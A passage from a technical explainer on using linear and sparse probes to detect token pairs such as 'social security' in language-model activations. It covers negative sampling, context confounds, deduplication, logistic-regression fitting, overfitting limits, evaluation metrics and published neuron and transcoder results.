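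Reporting a separate AUC for each type of negative is more informative. The combined AUC is their average, weighted by $m_1$ and $m_2$, and it can hide a weakness. Suppose a probe reads the current token perfectly but has an AUC of only 0.90 on missing-first negatives, perhaps from clues in the topic. If $m_1 = m_2$, its combined AUC is still 0.95. Separate AUCs also show when a probe reads only one token, because its AUC on one of the two types is then 0.5.

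A perfect score on both types rules out only single-token readouts. A probe that adds one point for each token present scores 2 on positives and 1 on all hard negatives, so its AUC is also 1. Distinguishing this additive code from a direction that represents the pair itself requires a balanced design with all four combinations of the two tokens (both, only the first, only the second, and neither).

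### Words, tokens and capitals

The bigram feature is a property of two tokens, but researchers usually choose pairs of words. If the first word is one token and the tokenizer splits the second into two, a probe at the last token tests for a sequence of three tokens and may need information from two positions back. The simplest solution is to keep only pairs in which each word is a single token. This excludes many rarer words and makes the list of pairs depend on the tokenizer. A comparison between models such as Gemma and Qwen should use only pairs whose words are single tokens in both models.

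A probe may be able to distinguish positives from negatives by capital letters or leading spaces alone. For example, the American benefit programme is usually written "Social Security", whereas "security" after other words is often lower-case. Suppose a researcher ignores case when collecting examples, and "security" is capitalised in 80% of the positives but only 20% of the missing-first negatives. A probe that detects only the capital then has an AUC of 0.80 on those negatives. This can't happen if the researcher matches exact token IDs, because every missing-first negative then contains the same *b* token as the positives. However, exact matching makes "social security" and "Social Security" separate features, each with fewer examples.

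### Context that gives the pair away

The 22 tokens before the pair in each 24-token excerpt often indicate the topic. "Social security" tends to appear in texts about pensions and taxes, while "security" without "social" before it is common in texts about computers. A probe can therefore partly separate the two by topic, without using any information about the token "social". Gurnee and colleagues call their task "easy" and say that the context probably contains many such clues.

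Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a possible example when they reused the "living room" task in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They trained a probe on the eight dictionary features that differed most between positives and negatives, and had a language model rank the features' descriptions by relevance. The top feature was active on mentions of living rooms, and the bottom one on objects and materials for scientific experiments. One guess is that "living" without "room" is common in biology papers, which would make a science feature useful for recognising negatives. On text in a different language, keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the probe's AUC by 0.024, so the other seven features together had slightly reduced its performance there.

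Linear probes for other concepts can have this weakness too. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes often classify accurately while relying heavily on features that predict a concept but aren't necessary for it.

One way to measure the problem is to train a classifier on the text alone. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this for probes that predict which capabilities a user's request needs. On the main test set, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B was right 94% of the time, and a classifier that only counted words was right 83% of the time. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe fell to 60% and the word counter to 39%. The probe therefore had information that the word counter lacked, but word counts alone could achieve much of its score on the main test set.

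For a bigram probe, the text classifier's input must exclude the last two tokens, because they contain the answer. If the classifier separates positives from missing-first negatives with an AUC of 0.8 using only the earlier 22 tokens, context is a serious confound. A probe that used this context and identified the current token perfectly could reach an AUC of 0.9 on the equal mixture of negatives. A simpler useful check is to classify the prompts by length alone. Balani and Panda did this and got an AUC of 0.69 with easy negatives, but only 0.53 with hard ones. Using excerpts of equal length, as Gurnee and colleagues did, removes the length clue.

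### Which tokens replace the missing one?

If the negatives share their context with the positives, the probe can't use context to tell them apart. A researcher could draw both from the same documents, or create negatives by editing the positives, for example by changing only "social" to "national" in "she applied for social security". Editing controls the context exactly, but it can produce strange text, such as "she applied for purple security". The probe might then learn to detect that the last words are surprising. Natural excerpts avoid this problem but bring back the topical clues, so it makes sense to test on both.

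The replacement tokens also need variety. If every missing-second negative for "social security" is "social media", the probe can succeed by detecting "media" without recognising "security". With natural excerpts, a few common replacements can dominate the negatives. The 21 pairs of Gurnee and colleagues include both "public health" and "mental health", and each can serve as a missing-first negative for the other, so a probe for "public health" could do well largely by detecting "mental".

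A researcher can limit how many examples any one replacement contributes and reserve some replacements for the test set. If the probe classifies "social" + "distancing" accurately after training only on other continuations, it has learned more than a list of exceptions. Close substitutes such as "societal security" are a stricter test, because the model may represent "societal" much like "social".

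### Duplicate text

The same text can appear on several web pages. If copies of an excerpt are in both the training and the test data, a probe can classify the test copy correctly by memorising the training copy. When a random split puts 80% of the examples in training, and a test excerpt has one copy elsewhere in the dataset, that copy has an 80% chance of being in the training data.

FineWeb still contains many duplicates. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*) built it from 96 snapshots of the web. Removing near-identical documents across all the snapshots left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on them barely improved. They therefore removed duplicates within each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens before further filtering, so a page that stayed online for years can appear many times.

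Duplicate pages matter more when the researcher searches more of the corpus. A random sample of a billion tokens is one part in 15,000 of the final 15-trillion-token collection. Even if a page has a copy in each of the other 95 snapshots, the chance that any of those copies is also in the sample is about 0.6%. But to collect 1,600 examples of a rare pair, a researcher has to search much more of the collection, and will find more copies. In *Primus* (2025), removing duplicates from 1.21 billion tokens of cybersecurity text selected from FineWeb left 0.23 billion.

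Passages that recur in otherwise different pages are another problem. A standard privacy notice that mentions "social security number" may be on thousands of sites, and FineWeb's method would not remove it because it targets documents that are at least 75% similar. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a language model and its training corpus, adds a step that finds repeated sequences of 500 bytes inside different documents. A 24-token excerpt is only about 100 bytes of English, so a probe dataset needs a shorter threshold. It is easier to compare the excerpts themselves and remove exact and near matches. The researcher should also keep all excerpts from one document on the same side of the split, because they share a topic and often a style.

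### Should some negatives contain neither token?

Both recipes leave out negatives with neither *a* nor *b*, although such positions make up nearly all of ordinary text. A probe trained only on hard negatives may therefore respond to unrelated phrases. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that did this even though they separated a pair almost perfectly from both types of hard negatives.

For rare pairs, even a small error rate can make most detections false. If a pair occurs at one position in 200,000, a probe that finds every occurrence but also responds to one in 1,000 other positions makes about 200 false detections for every correct one. A sample of a few hundred random negatives would probably contain none of these errors. Estimating a rate this low takes hundreds of thousands of positions, but labeling them takes no extra work, so the researcher only has to run the model.

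If the probe is meant to work on ordinary text, its training data should include negatives with neither token. In the test data, these negatives should be scored separately from the hard negatives, because mixing the two raises the single-token baseline's score.

### How strongly associated pairs limit the result

Selection by PMI favours pairs like "San Francisco", which are the most useful for a model to store as units. Probes might therefore succeed on most of the 1,500 selected pairs but fail on many of the other 10,114 that passed the count filter, and on many of the millions of rarer pairs.

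Some pairs can't qualify, however often they occur, because their second word is too common. The PMI of a pair equals the logarithm of $p(b \mid a)/p(b)$, so it cannot exceed $\log(1/p(b))$. In the Wikipedia sample, "the" makes up about 6.6% of the words. Even if "the" followed every "of", the PMI of "of the" would be $\log_2(1/0.066) \approx 3.9$, below the lowest selected value of 5.26.

Strong association also affects the negatives. In the Wikipedia sample, only 28% of occurrences of "Francisco" don't follow "San", and many of those are probably people's names. Missing-first negatives for this pair therefore tend to come from a different kind of text than the positives. The contexts would probably overlap more for a pair of loosely associated words. The pairs with the highest PMI may be easier to classify both because the model is more likely to merge them and because the surrounding text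 is more useful for telling positives from negatives.

A researcher could check this by sorting the 11,614 pairs into PMI bands, sampling equally from each, and comparing the probe's AUC with that of a classifier that sees only the preceding text. If both AUCs rise with PMI, context explains at least part of the trend, but if only the probe's rises, merging becomes a more likely explanation.

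## How is the probe trained and scored?

Fitting a probe to a few thousand labelled excerpts takes seconds. But the residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so a linear probe can fit almost any labels, including meaningless ones. A researcher therefore has to hold out some of the data from fitting and choose a score on which a useless probe would do poorly.

### The logistic model and its loss

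Let $x_i$ be the residual-stream vector at the last token of excerpt $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the excerpt ends with the pair and 0 otherwise. The probe has one weight for each dimension, collected in the vector $w$, and a constant $w_0$. Its estimate of the probability that the pair is present is

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot x_i + w_0), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

A weighted sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12.

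Training looks for the weights with the smallest loss. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, use logistic probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In essence, their loss is

$$J(w, w_0) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The average over the $n$ training examples is the cross-entropy. A positive example given a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01 to the sum, one given 0.5 adds 0.69, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the loss most. The last term is the L2 penalty, which grows with the squared length of $w$. Without it, the loss may have no minimum. If some weights separate the training examples perfectly, doubling the weights and the constant moves every probability closer to its label and lowers the cross-entropy, and this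 can be repeated without limit.

When one class is larger, a researcher can also multiply each example's cross-entropy by a class weight. Gurnee and colleagues use four negatives for every positive, so each positive would count four times as much as a negative. Raising the weight of the positives makes the probe miss fewer of them but produce more false detections.

### Finding the weights

The gradient of the loss shows how it changes as the weights change:

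$$\nabla_w J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)\,x_i + 2\alpha w$$

Each example adds its activation vector, multiplied by the probe's error on it, to the gradient. Suppose a probe for "social security" currently gives two negatives, "national security" and "social media", probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05. The first adds 0.9 times its vector and the second adds 0.05 times its vector. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the negatives that most resemble positives influence the weights most.

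Newton's method also uses the curvature of the loss, and so needs far fewer steps than following the gradient alone. Put the constant and the weights into one vector $\theta = (w_0, w)$, and let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the examples, each with a 1 in front. Let $S$ be a diagonal matrix with entries $s_i = p_i(1-p_i)$, and let $D$ be the identity matrix with a zero in the position of the constant, which carries no penalty. Each step then computes

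$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - H^{-1}\nabla_\theta J, \qquad H = \frac{1}{n}X^{\top} S X + 2\alpha D$$

Substituting the gradient and rearranging gives an equivalent form:

$$\theta \leftarrow \left(X^{\top} S X + 2\alpha n D\right)^{-1} X^{\top} S z, \qquad z_i = w\cdot x_i + w_0 + \frac{y_i - p_i}{s_i}$$

This is the solution to a weighted least-squares problem with targets $z_i$ and weights $s_i$. Both change after every step, which is why the method is called "iteratively reweighted least squares". The weight $s_i$ is 0.25 for an example on the probe's decision boundary and about 0.01 for one to which the probe assigns a probability of 0.99.

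Shabalin and Piotrowski fit their bigram probes this way, on small sets of neurons or transcoder features. This method is also practical for the full residual stream of Gemma 3 4B, which has 2,560 dimensions, because $H$ has only about 6.6 million entries. Speed matters because trying eight penalties at each of the model's 34 layers for 1,500 pairs requires 408,000 fits. The loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and two researchers with the same data and penalty will get the same probe.

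### The procedure step by step

1. Divide the excerpts into training, validation and test sets, for example 60%, 20% and 20%, with all excerpts from one document in the same set.
2. Run the language model on every excerpt and save the residual-stream vector at the second token of the pair, after each layer.
3. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate on the training set. In all three sets, subtract that mean and divide by that standard deviation.
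4. Fit a probe on the training set for every combination of layer and penalty. Wang and colleagues try eight values of $\alpha$, each twice the one before, from 0.25 to 32.
5. Choose the layer and penalty with the highest AUC on the validation set. If the probe has to give yes-or-no answers, choose its threshold there too.
6. Score the chosen probe on the test set, once.

Step 3 matters because the penalty applies equally to all weights. A coordinate with very large values can dominate the weighted sum with a tiny weight that the penalty barely shrinks. Standardising removes this advantage, but it also treats the coordinates as meaningful units, which they are not in the residual stream. To add the probe vector to the activations, the researcher must first convert it to the model's own coordinates by dividing each weight by that coordinate's standard deviation.

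A researcher can also skip the search in steps 4 and 5 by fixing the penalty in advance and reporting the result for every layer. Dalton (2026) did this in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, training logistic probes on the residual stream of Olmo 3 7B to detect whether a column of an addition problem receives a carry. However, a penalty that works well for one layer may work poorly for another.

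### Almost any labels fit the training data

A linear probe on 2,560 dimensions can almost certainly fit the labels of 3,200 excerpts perfectly, even if each label is chosen by a coin toss.

The reason is a counting result associated with the engineer Thomas Cover. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, showed that a family of separating surfaces with $d$ adjustable parameters has a natural capacity of $2d$ points. The underlying formula, which Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, proves and traces to earlier mathematicians, counts the labellings of $n$ points that a plane through the origin can separate in $d$ dimensions:

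$$C(n, d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{i}$$

It assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Take a separable labelling of $n$ points and add one more point. If some separating plane passes exactly through the new point, a slight tilt puts the point on either side, so both labels work and one labelling becomes two. If no such plane exists, only one label works. Forcing a plane through a given point uses up one dimension, so the first case arises $C(n, d-1)$ times. This gives

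$$C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d-1)$$

and repeated substitution, starting from the two possible labels of a single point, leads to the sum above.

The probe's constant acts as one extra dimension, so here $d = 2{,}561$. Dividing $C(n,d)$ by the $2^n$ possible labellings gives the probability that random labels are separable, which equals the probability of at most $d-1$ heads in $n-1$ tosses of a fair coin. With 3,200 examples, this is the chance of at most 2,560 heads in 3,199 tosses. The expected number of heads is about 1,600 with a standard deviation of 28, so 2,560 is 34 standard deviations above the mean. The chance that random labels are *not* separable is less than $10^{-250}$. If the researcher trains on 80% of the excerpts, the training set has only 2,560 examples, one fewer than the probe has parameters, and every labelling is separable.

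The probability that random labels are separable falls sharply, from 96% with 5,000 examples to 50% with 5,122 (twice the number of parameters) and 4% with 5,250.

Real activations need not be in general position. In a model that adds no position vectors to the embeddings, every positive for "social security" has the same embedding at its last token as every missing-first negative, because the token is "security" in both, so no probe on the embeddings can separate them. Once attention has mixed in the context, the vectors differ from excerpt to excerpt, and the probe again has too much freedom in fitting them.

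Perfect accuracy on the training data is therefore no evidence that a pair is linearly accessible. The training labels also don't determine how the probe will classify new text. In Cover's 1964 report, a new point is ambiguous if some planes that separate the training data put it on one side and some on the other. With random labels and fewer than two examples per parameter, nearly every new point is ambiguous in high dimensions. With four examples per parameter, the formula still gives about a third as ambiguous.

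Probes can still work on new text because real data differ from this random case. Activations with the same label may cluster together, and the penalty favours a boundary that leaves some distance to both classes. Cover mentions both effects but does not analyse them. Dalton's probes show that they can matter. At the end of the prompt, each probe had at most 192 training examples in 4,096 dimensions, so it could have fitted any labels. On new problems, the probes for incoming carries were right 71–74% of the time on average across layers, compared with 57% for always giving the more common answer. These test results show that the probes had found some information about carries but were far from reliable, which training accuracy could not have shown.

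### Subtracting the class means

A simpler probe needs no fitting. The researcher averages the activations of the positives and of the negatives, and uses the difference between the two averages as the weight vector:

$$w = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

The difference of means gives the average change in activations when the pair is present, but it is not adjusted for other features that vary within both classes. In the earlier example, the pair "social security" adds $(1, 0)$ to the activations. Suppose a strongly expressed topic adds $(1.2, 1.6)$ to half of the positives and half of the negatives. The topic cancels out of the difference of means, which is still $(1, 0)$. But a positive without the topic scores 1 and a negative with it scores 1.2, so a quarter of all comparisons between a positive and a negative are wrong and the AUC is 0.75. Logistic regression can learn the weights $(1, -0.75)$,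 which cancel the topic and separate the classes perfectly.

The two methods are connected through the penalty. When $\alpha$ is very large, the weights are so small that the probe gives nearly the same probability to every example. Setting the gradient to zero then yields

$$w \approx \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{2\alpha}\,(\mu_{+} - \mu_{-})$$

where $\pi$ is the share of positives. A heavily penalised logistic probe on standardised activations is thus almost the same as a difference of means, and lowering the penalty lets it use correlations between coordinates. With only a few hundred examples, estimates of those correlations are poor and the difference of means may do better on new text. With thousands, logistic regression is usually the stronger test of whether *any* linear readout can detect the pair.

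The difference of means also depends directly on the mixture of negatives. If all of them are missing-first, the current token is the same in both classes, so its embedding cancels and the vector mostly reflects the previous token. The vector mostly reflects the current token if all the negatives are missing-second.

### Probes that use only a few coordinates

A full-vector probe can give weight to every coordinate, while a *k*-sparse probe can use at most *k* of them. Gurnee and colleagues apply *k*-sparse probes to MLP neurons, and with $k = 1$ the probe tests a single neuron.

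Finding the best set of neurons is hard because the 10,240 neurons in one layer of Gemma 3 4B form about $9 \times 10^{17}$ different sets of five. Researchers therefore usually rank neurons one at a time, for instance by the difference in their mean activation between positives and negatives. Neurons can also be ranked by their weights in a probe trained with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. Gurnee and colleagues add two methods. One fits a probe, keeps the neurons with the largest weights and repeats this with fewer and fewer neurons. The other uses an optimisation algorithm that can find a provably optimal set, but it is practical only for small *k*. With every method, the last step is to fit an ordinary logistic regression to the selected neurons.

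Ranking neurons individually can discard useful ones. In Haufe and colleagues' example, the best readout needs the heartbeat channel, but a ranking by mean difference would put that channel last because its mean is the same in both conditions. Even the exact algorithm could miss such a neuron, because Gurnee and colleagues first narrow the candidates by mean difference to save time.

Sparse probes suit neurons because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, but the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. Suppose a pair adds a vector five times as long as the standard deviation of the noise, which is the same in every direction. If the vector lies along one coordinate, a 1-sparse probe has an AUC of 0.9998. If the space is then rotated so that the vector spreads evenly over all 2,560 coordinates, the model behaves as before and a full-vector probe still scores 0.9998. But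 the best single coordinate now contains only a fiftieth of the signal, so the 1-sparse probe's AUC falls to 0.53. A sparse probe's failure on the residual stream may therefore reflect the choice of axes more than whether the pair is linearly accessible.

A sparse probe's success can be hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues joined the hidden states of all layers into one long vector and used an L1 penalty to select about ten coordinates, or 0.01% of the total. Probes on these coordinates detected ungrammatical sentences well, but probes on random sets of the same size also did better than chance, which suggests that the information is spread widely. The selected coordinates had the largest advantage over random ones when the sets were smallest.

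Sparse probes are much less able to overfit than dense ones. On 3,200 examples, a probe with one weight and a constant can produce only 6,400 of the $2^{3200}$ possible labellings. Choosing the best of 10,240 neurons raises this to at most about 65.5 million, which is still a tiny fraction of the total.

### Accuracy, AUC, precision and recall

Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly. It is informative only when compared with the accuracy of a trivial rule. Dalton also trained probes to predict a digit of the sum before the model had written it. They averaged 19–23% accuracy, about twice the 10% expected from random guessing among ten digits. But always naming the most common digit would have been right 25% of the time, so the probes had found nothing useful.

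AUC compares every positive with every negative. If $f$ is the probe's score, and there are $n_+$ positives and $n_-$ negatives, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_{+}n_{-}}\sum_{i \in +}\;\sum_{j \in -}\Big(\mathbf{1}[f(x_i) > f(x_j)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = f(x_j)]\Big)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. AUC needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing layers and pairs. With equal numbers of the two kinds of hard negatives, the single-token baseline has an AUC of 0.75, which the probe needs to beat.

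Precision and recall describe a probe with a fixed threshold. Let TP be the number of positives it detects, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of negatives it wrongly detects:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Gurnee and colleagues use precision and recall to diagnose what a neuron responds to. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to several unrelated things or to something broader than the feature. If the feature is "social security", for example, the neuron might respond to any phrase that ends in "security". High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron responds to something narrower, such as "social security" only in texts about pensions.

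### A good probe can be wrong 99 times in 100

Precision depends on how common the pair is. If the pair occurs at a fraction $\pi$ of positions, and the probe has recall $r$ and a false-positive rate $f$ (the share of negatives it wrongly detects), then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

If a pair occurs once in 100,000 positions, ten million positions of text contain 100 occurrences. A probe with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would find 95 of them but also respond at about 10,000 other positions, so its precision would be $95/10{,}095$, or 0.94%. On a test set that is half positives, the same two rates would give a precision of 99.9%.

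The table keeps recall at 95%. Its last row has the frequency of the rarest pairs that Shabalin and Piotrowski admitted.

| Frequency of the pair | Precision at a 0.1% false-positive rate | False-positive rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 1 in 1,050 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.7% | 1 in 10,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.94% | 1 in 105,000 |
| 1 in 333,000 | 0.28% | 1 in 351,000 |

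One fifth of Shabalin and Piotrowski's 1,600 negatives is 320 examples. Even if a probe classifies all 320 correctly, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 0.9%, far above the rates in the table. This limit applies only to hard negatives.

The probe's probabilities are also misleading on ordinary text, because its constant term reflects the share of positives in training. If that share falls from one half to one in 100,000, subtracting about 11.5 from the weighted sum corrects for the change, but only if the negatives in training were typical, which hard negatives are not. It is safer to choose the threshold on a long stretch of ordinary text and exclude that text from the test.

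A pair can be linearly accessible on the test set even if the probe has low precision on running text, because the two results are measured on different collections of text. Low precision on running text rules out using the probe as a detector, for example to collect new occurrences of the pair without checking them.

### Choosing the layer without using the test data

If a probe has learned nothing, its AUC on 320 positives and 320 negatives varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.023. The best of 34 layers would then score about 0.55 on average if the layers varied independently. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is probably smaller, but averaging over 1,500 pairs doesn't remove it because choosing the best layer raises the expected score for every pair.

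Shabalin and Piotrowski choose the layer differently in two parts of the same paper. For a general benchmark of 113 classification tasks, they report the layer with the highest test AUC, which makes the scores somewhat too high. For the bigram probes, they avoid this bias by choosing the layer on validation data. Dalton's full results suggest how large the bias could be. For one model and one position in the text, accuracy on incoming carries ranged from 65.5% to 77.4% across 32 layers, with a mean of 71.1%. Reporting only the best layer would have given a score about six points above the mean. Part of that gap may be a real difference between layers, but how much can't be determined from the test data alone.

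### Uncertainty over many pairs

For a single pair, the uncertainty comes from the limited number of test excerpts. With 320 positives, 320 negatives and an AUC of 0.95, the standard error is about 0.009. More data reduces the uncertainty. For example, one of Wang and colleagues' probes has a 95% confidence interval of 0.73–0.74 on a benchmark of 134,000 sentences and 0.66–0.70 on one of 2,412.

The bootstrap is a common way to get such an interval. It draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The units drawn should be independent. Dalton draws whole arithmetic problems because several activations can come from the same problem. For bigram probes, the equivalent is to draw whole documents.

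A claim about token pairs in general needs a confidence interval over pairs. The researcher can get this interval by computing one AUC per pair and bootstrapping the pairs. Pooling the 1,500 test sets of 640 excerpts would give 960,000 examples and a tiny standard error, but the study would still have only 1,500 pairs. The pairs aren't fully independent either, since some, such as "public health" and "mental health", share a token and may share excerpts. Resampling all pairs with the same second token together would account for part of this dependence.

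The best way to compare two methods is to subtract their scores on each pair and then average the differences, because a difficult pair lowers both scores. Shabalin and Piotrowski do this on the 113 tasks and find that single neurons beat single transcoder features by 0.011 ± 0.007 in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.071 ± 0.012 in Gemma 2 2B. The advantage is clear in Gemma but doubtful in Llama.

The mean also doesn't show how scores vary across pairs. If 90% of pairs have an AUC of 0.99 and the rest are at the single-token baseline of 0.75, the mean is 0.966, the same as if every pair scored 0.966. Reporting the tenth percentile or the number of pairs that clearly beat the baseline would distinguish these cases. But with 1,500 separate tests at the 5% level, about 75 pairs would appear to beat the baseline by chance even if no probe were better than it.

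## What have probes for token pairs found?

Probes on real language models usually separate a token pair from hard negatives almost perfectly. But most published probes use MLP neurons or dictionary features rather than the full residual stream, and many of the neurons they select respond more strongly to something other than the pair. The closest test to a full residual-stream probe covers only 21 pairs.

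### Neurons that respond to compound words

Gurnee and colleagues probed the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for 21 compounds such as "prime factors" and "social security". For each compound, they found many individual neurons that almost perfectly distinguished the pair from both types of hard negatives.

When tested on much more text, the same neurons each responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in layer 1 of the smallest model is active on "prime factors" but also on "International Coven". Over 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". A researcher would have called it a German neuron from its strongest activations alone, or a "prime factors" neuron from the probe's score alone. All the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision.

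Small groups of neurons did better. For "social security", the researchers picked three neurons in the same layer. Each is more active on the pair than on phrases with only one of the two words, but some unrelated phrases activate it even more. Those unrelated phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so adding the three activations helps. For example, if each neuron's activation is 2 on "social security", and an unrelated phrase produces 4 on one neuron and 0 on the others, the sum is 6 for the pair and 4 for the phrase. In the real model, the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination in the text they examined.

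Gurnee and colleagues concluded that early layers store token pairs in superposition. Their first premise is that a model has to recognise more features than it has neurons. They point out that GPT-3 has 5 million neurons and can probably recognise more people than that, and that most names take several tokens. Their second premise is that individual neurons are meaningful units. Otherwise, a pair could be spread over several neurons just because its direction doesn't line up with the axes, even in a layer with enough neurons for every feature.

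To support the second premise, the researchers compared the 50 best neurons in early layers of Pythia 1B with the 50 best directions from random mixtures of all the neurons. The neurons had higher F1 scores, and for most pairs, one to five neurons stood out from the rest. The researchers think the comparison understates the difference, because clues in the surrounding text help the random directions too. As they let the probe use more neurons, its test loss fell steadily and then stopped improving. They suggest that the number of neurons at which it stopped improving may indicate how many the model uses for a pair.

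The evidence for superposition is good but indirect. By the researchers' definition, conclusive proof requires finding more features than neurons, but they tested 21 pairs in layers of up to 16,384 neurons. It is also unclear how much of this evidence applies to the residual stream. In Pythia 1B, the MLP compresses 8,192 neurons into a 2,048-dimensional output, so a pair that three neurons detect cleanly could be harder to read from the residual stream.

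The number of neurons needed to reach a given score for compound words hardly changed with model size, though it fell in larger models for some other features, such as programming languages. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that compound words are common enough for even the smallest model to learn.

### A test of 1,500 pairs

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoder features in Gemma 3 4B on 113 general tasks. The best single neuron did better on 70 tasks, the best single transcoder feature did better on 18, and they tied on 25. The tasks where transcoders did better were consistently the compound-word tasks of Gurnee and colleagues, so Shabalin and Piotrowski built a much larger set of 1,500 token pairs to see whether the pattern held.

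They probed the first six layers of three models. A layer 0 neuron can respond to a pair in Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, where the MLP comes after the attention block within each layer, but not in Pythia. They counted each neuron as two units, one for its positive and one for its negative activations, and gave the probe either the highest-ranked unit or the top eight. The AUC columns below show the lowest and highest layer averages over the 1,500 pairs.

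| Model and units | AUC, one unit | AUC, eight units | Strongest example contains the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.854–0.891 | 0.982–0.991 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder | 0.964–0.988 | 0.988–0.996 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.946–0.960 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder | 0.977–0.992 | 0.996–0.999 | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons | 0.723–0.873 | 0.895–0.987 | 0.9% |
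| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, routed neurons | 0.873–0.957 | 0.957–0.997 | 20.1% |

In both models that had a transcoder, probes on transcoder features outperformed probes on neurons in every layer, and the gap was widest when the probe used a single unit. Part of that gap may come from the number of candidates, since Gemma's transcoder has about 262,000 features per layer, compared with 20,480 neuron units.

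The AUCs look less impressive when compared with the single-token baseline of 0.75. Single neurons in Gemma 3 4B score clearly above it, but not close to perfect. In layer 0 of Gemma 4, the best single neurons outside the routed experts average 0.723, below the baseline.

The last column comes from a separate check. For each pair, Shabalin and Piotrowski took the unit with the best score across all six layers, found the passage of web text that activated it most, and checked whether the passage contained the pair. The pair was missing in all 1,500 cases for Gemma 3 4B's neurons and present in about 1,130 for the transcoder features.

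### How a neuron can pass one test and fail the other

The probe's test set contains only the pair and phrases with one of its two tokens. A neuron could have an activation of 3 on "social security", at most 1 on "national security" or "social media", and 9 on the end of some chemical name. Its AUC would be 1 because the test set has no chemical names, even though its strongest activation in ordinary text would be on the chemical name. So the 1,500-pair result is what we would expect if most early neurons are like the "prime factors" neuron in Pythia.

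Shabalin and Piotrowski illustrate the conflict by contrasting a mean AUC of 0.988 for neurons with a match rate close to zero. They don't state which model or how many neurons the 0.988 refers to. It is near the scores for eight neurons and far above the layer averages for one neuron in Gemma 3 4B, although choosing the best layer for each pair would raise those averages. The match rate always describes one unit, so if the 0.988 comes from probes with several neurons, it would be fairer to compare a match rate of 0.0% with a single-neuron AUC of somewhat more than 0.89. The two measures still conflict, since single neurons in Qwen 3 4B average about 0.95, yet the strongest example contained the pair in only nine of the 1,500 cases.

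The check is also a harsh one, since a single passage decides it. A neuron that responded to "social security" 99 times out of 100 would fail if the hundredth activation were the strongest. Equally, a unit can pass and still respond to plenty of other phrases. (The paper's methods section describes a version that uses the ten strongest examples, but the reported rates use only the top one.)

More importantly for residual-stream probes, a combination of neurons could match a pair even when the match rate for single neurons is zero. The three "social security" neurons in Pythia were much more specific together than apart, and a full-vector probe can combine thousands of coordinates. It would be easy to test such a probe the same way, by applying it to a few million tokens of ordinary text and checking whether its highest scores fall on the pair.

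The routed neurons in the table belong to a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Each layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 128 routed experts with 704 neurons each, and eight of them process any given token. A shared expert with 2,112 neurons processes every token. Each layer therefore has about 90,000 routed neurons, compared with 10,240 neurons per layer in Gemma 3 4B. Shabalin and Piotrowski think this larger number explains why 20.1% of the selected routed neurons matched their pair. Routing may also help, because a neuron can't respond to an unrelated phrase if the router sends that phrase to other experts.

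### What dictionary features add

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B, a standard one and a "Matryoshka" one, which during training must often reproduce the layer's output with only the first part of its list of features. Their AUCs were about the same, but the match rate was 2.6% for the standard transcoder and 21.7% for the Matryoshka one. Both describe the same layers of the same model, so the eightfold difference comes from how the transcoders were trained. The 75.6% for Gemma is therefore not proof that the model represents most of these pairs as units and that transcoders reveal them.

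They are uncertain how far the original model represents such features. They also found that many transcoder features don't reappear when the transcoder is retrained. They trained two transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, each with about 262,000 features, from different random starting points. Only about 20,000 features appeared in both, and most of those were near-copies of single neurons. Bigram features can hardly be copies of single neurons, because no neuron matched their token pairs. But layer 22 is far above the six layers of the bigram test, and features there may be less stable than in early layers.

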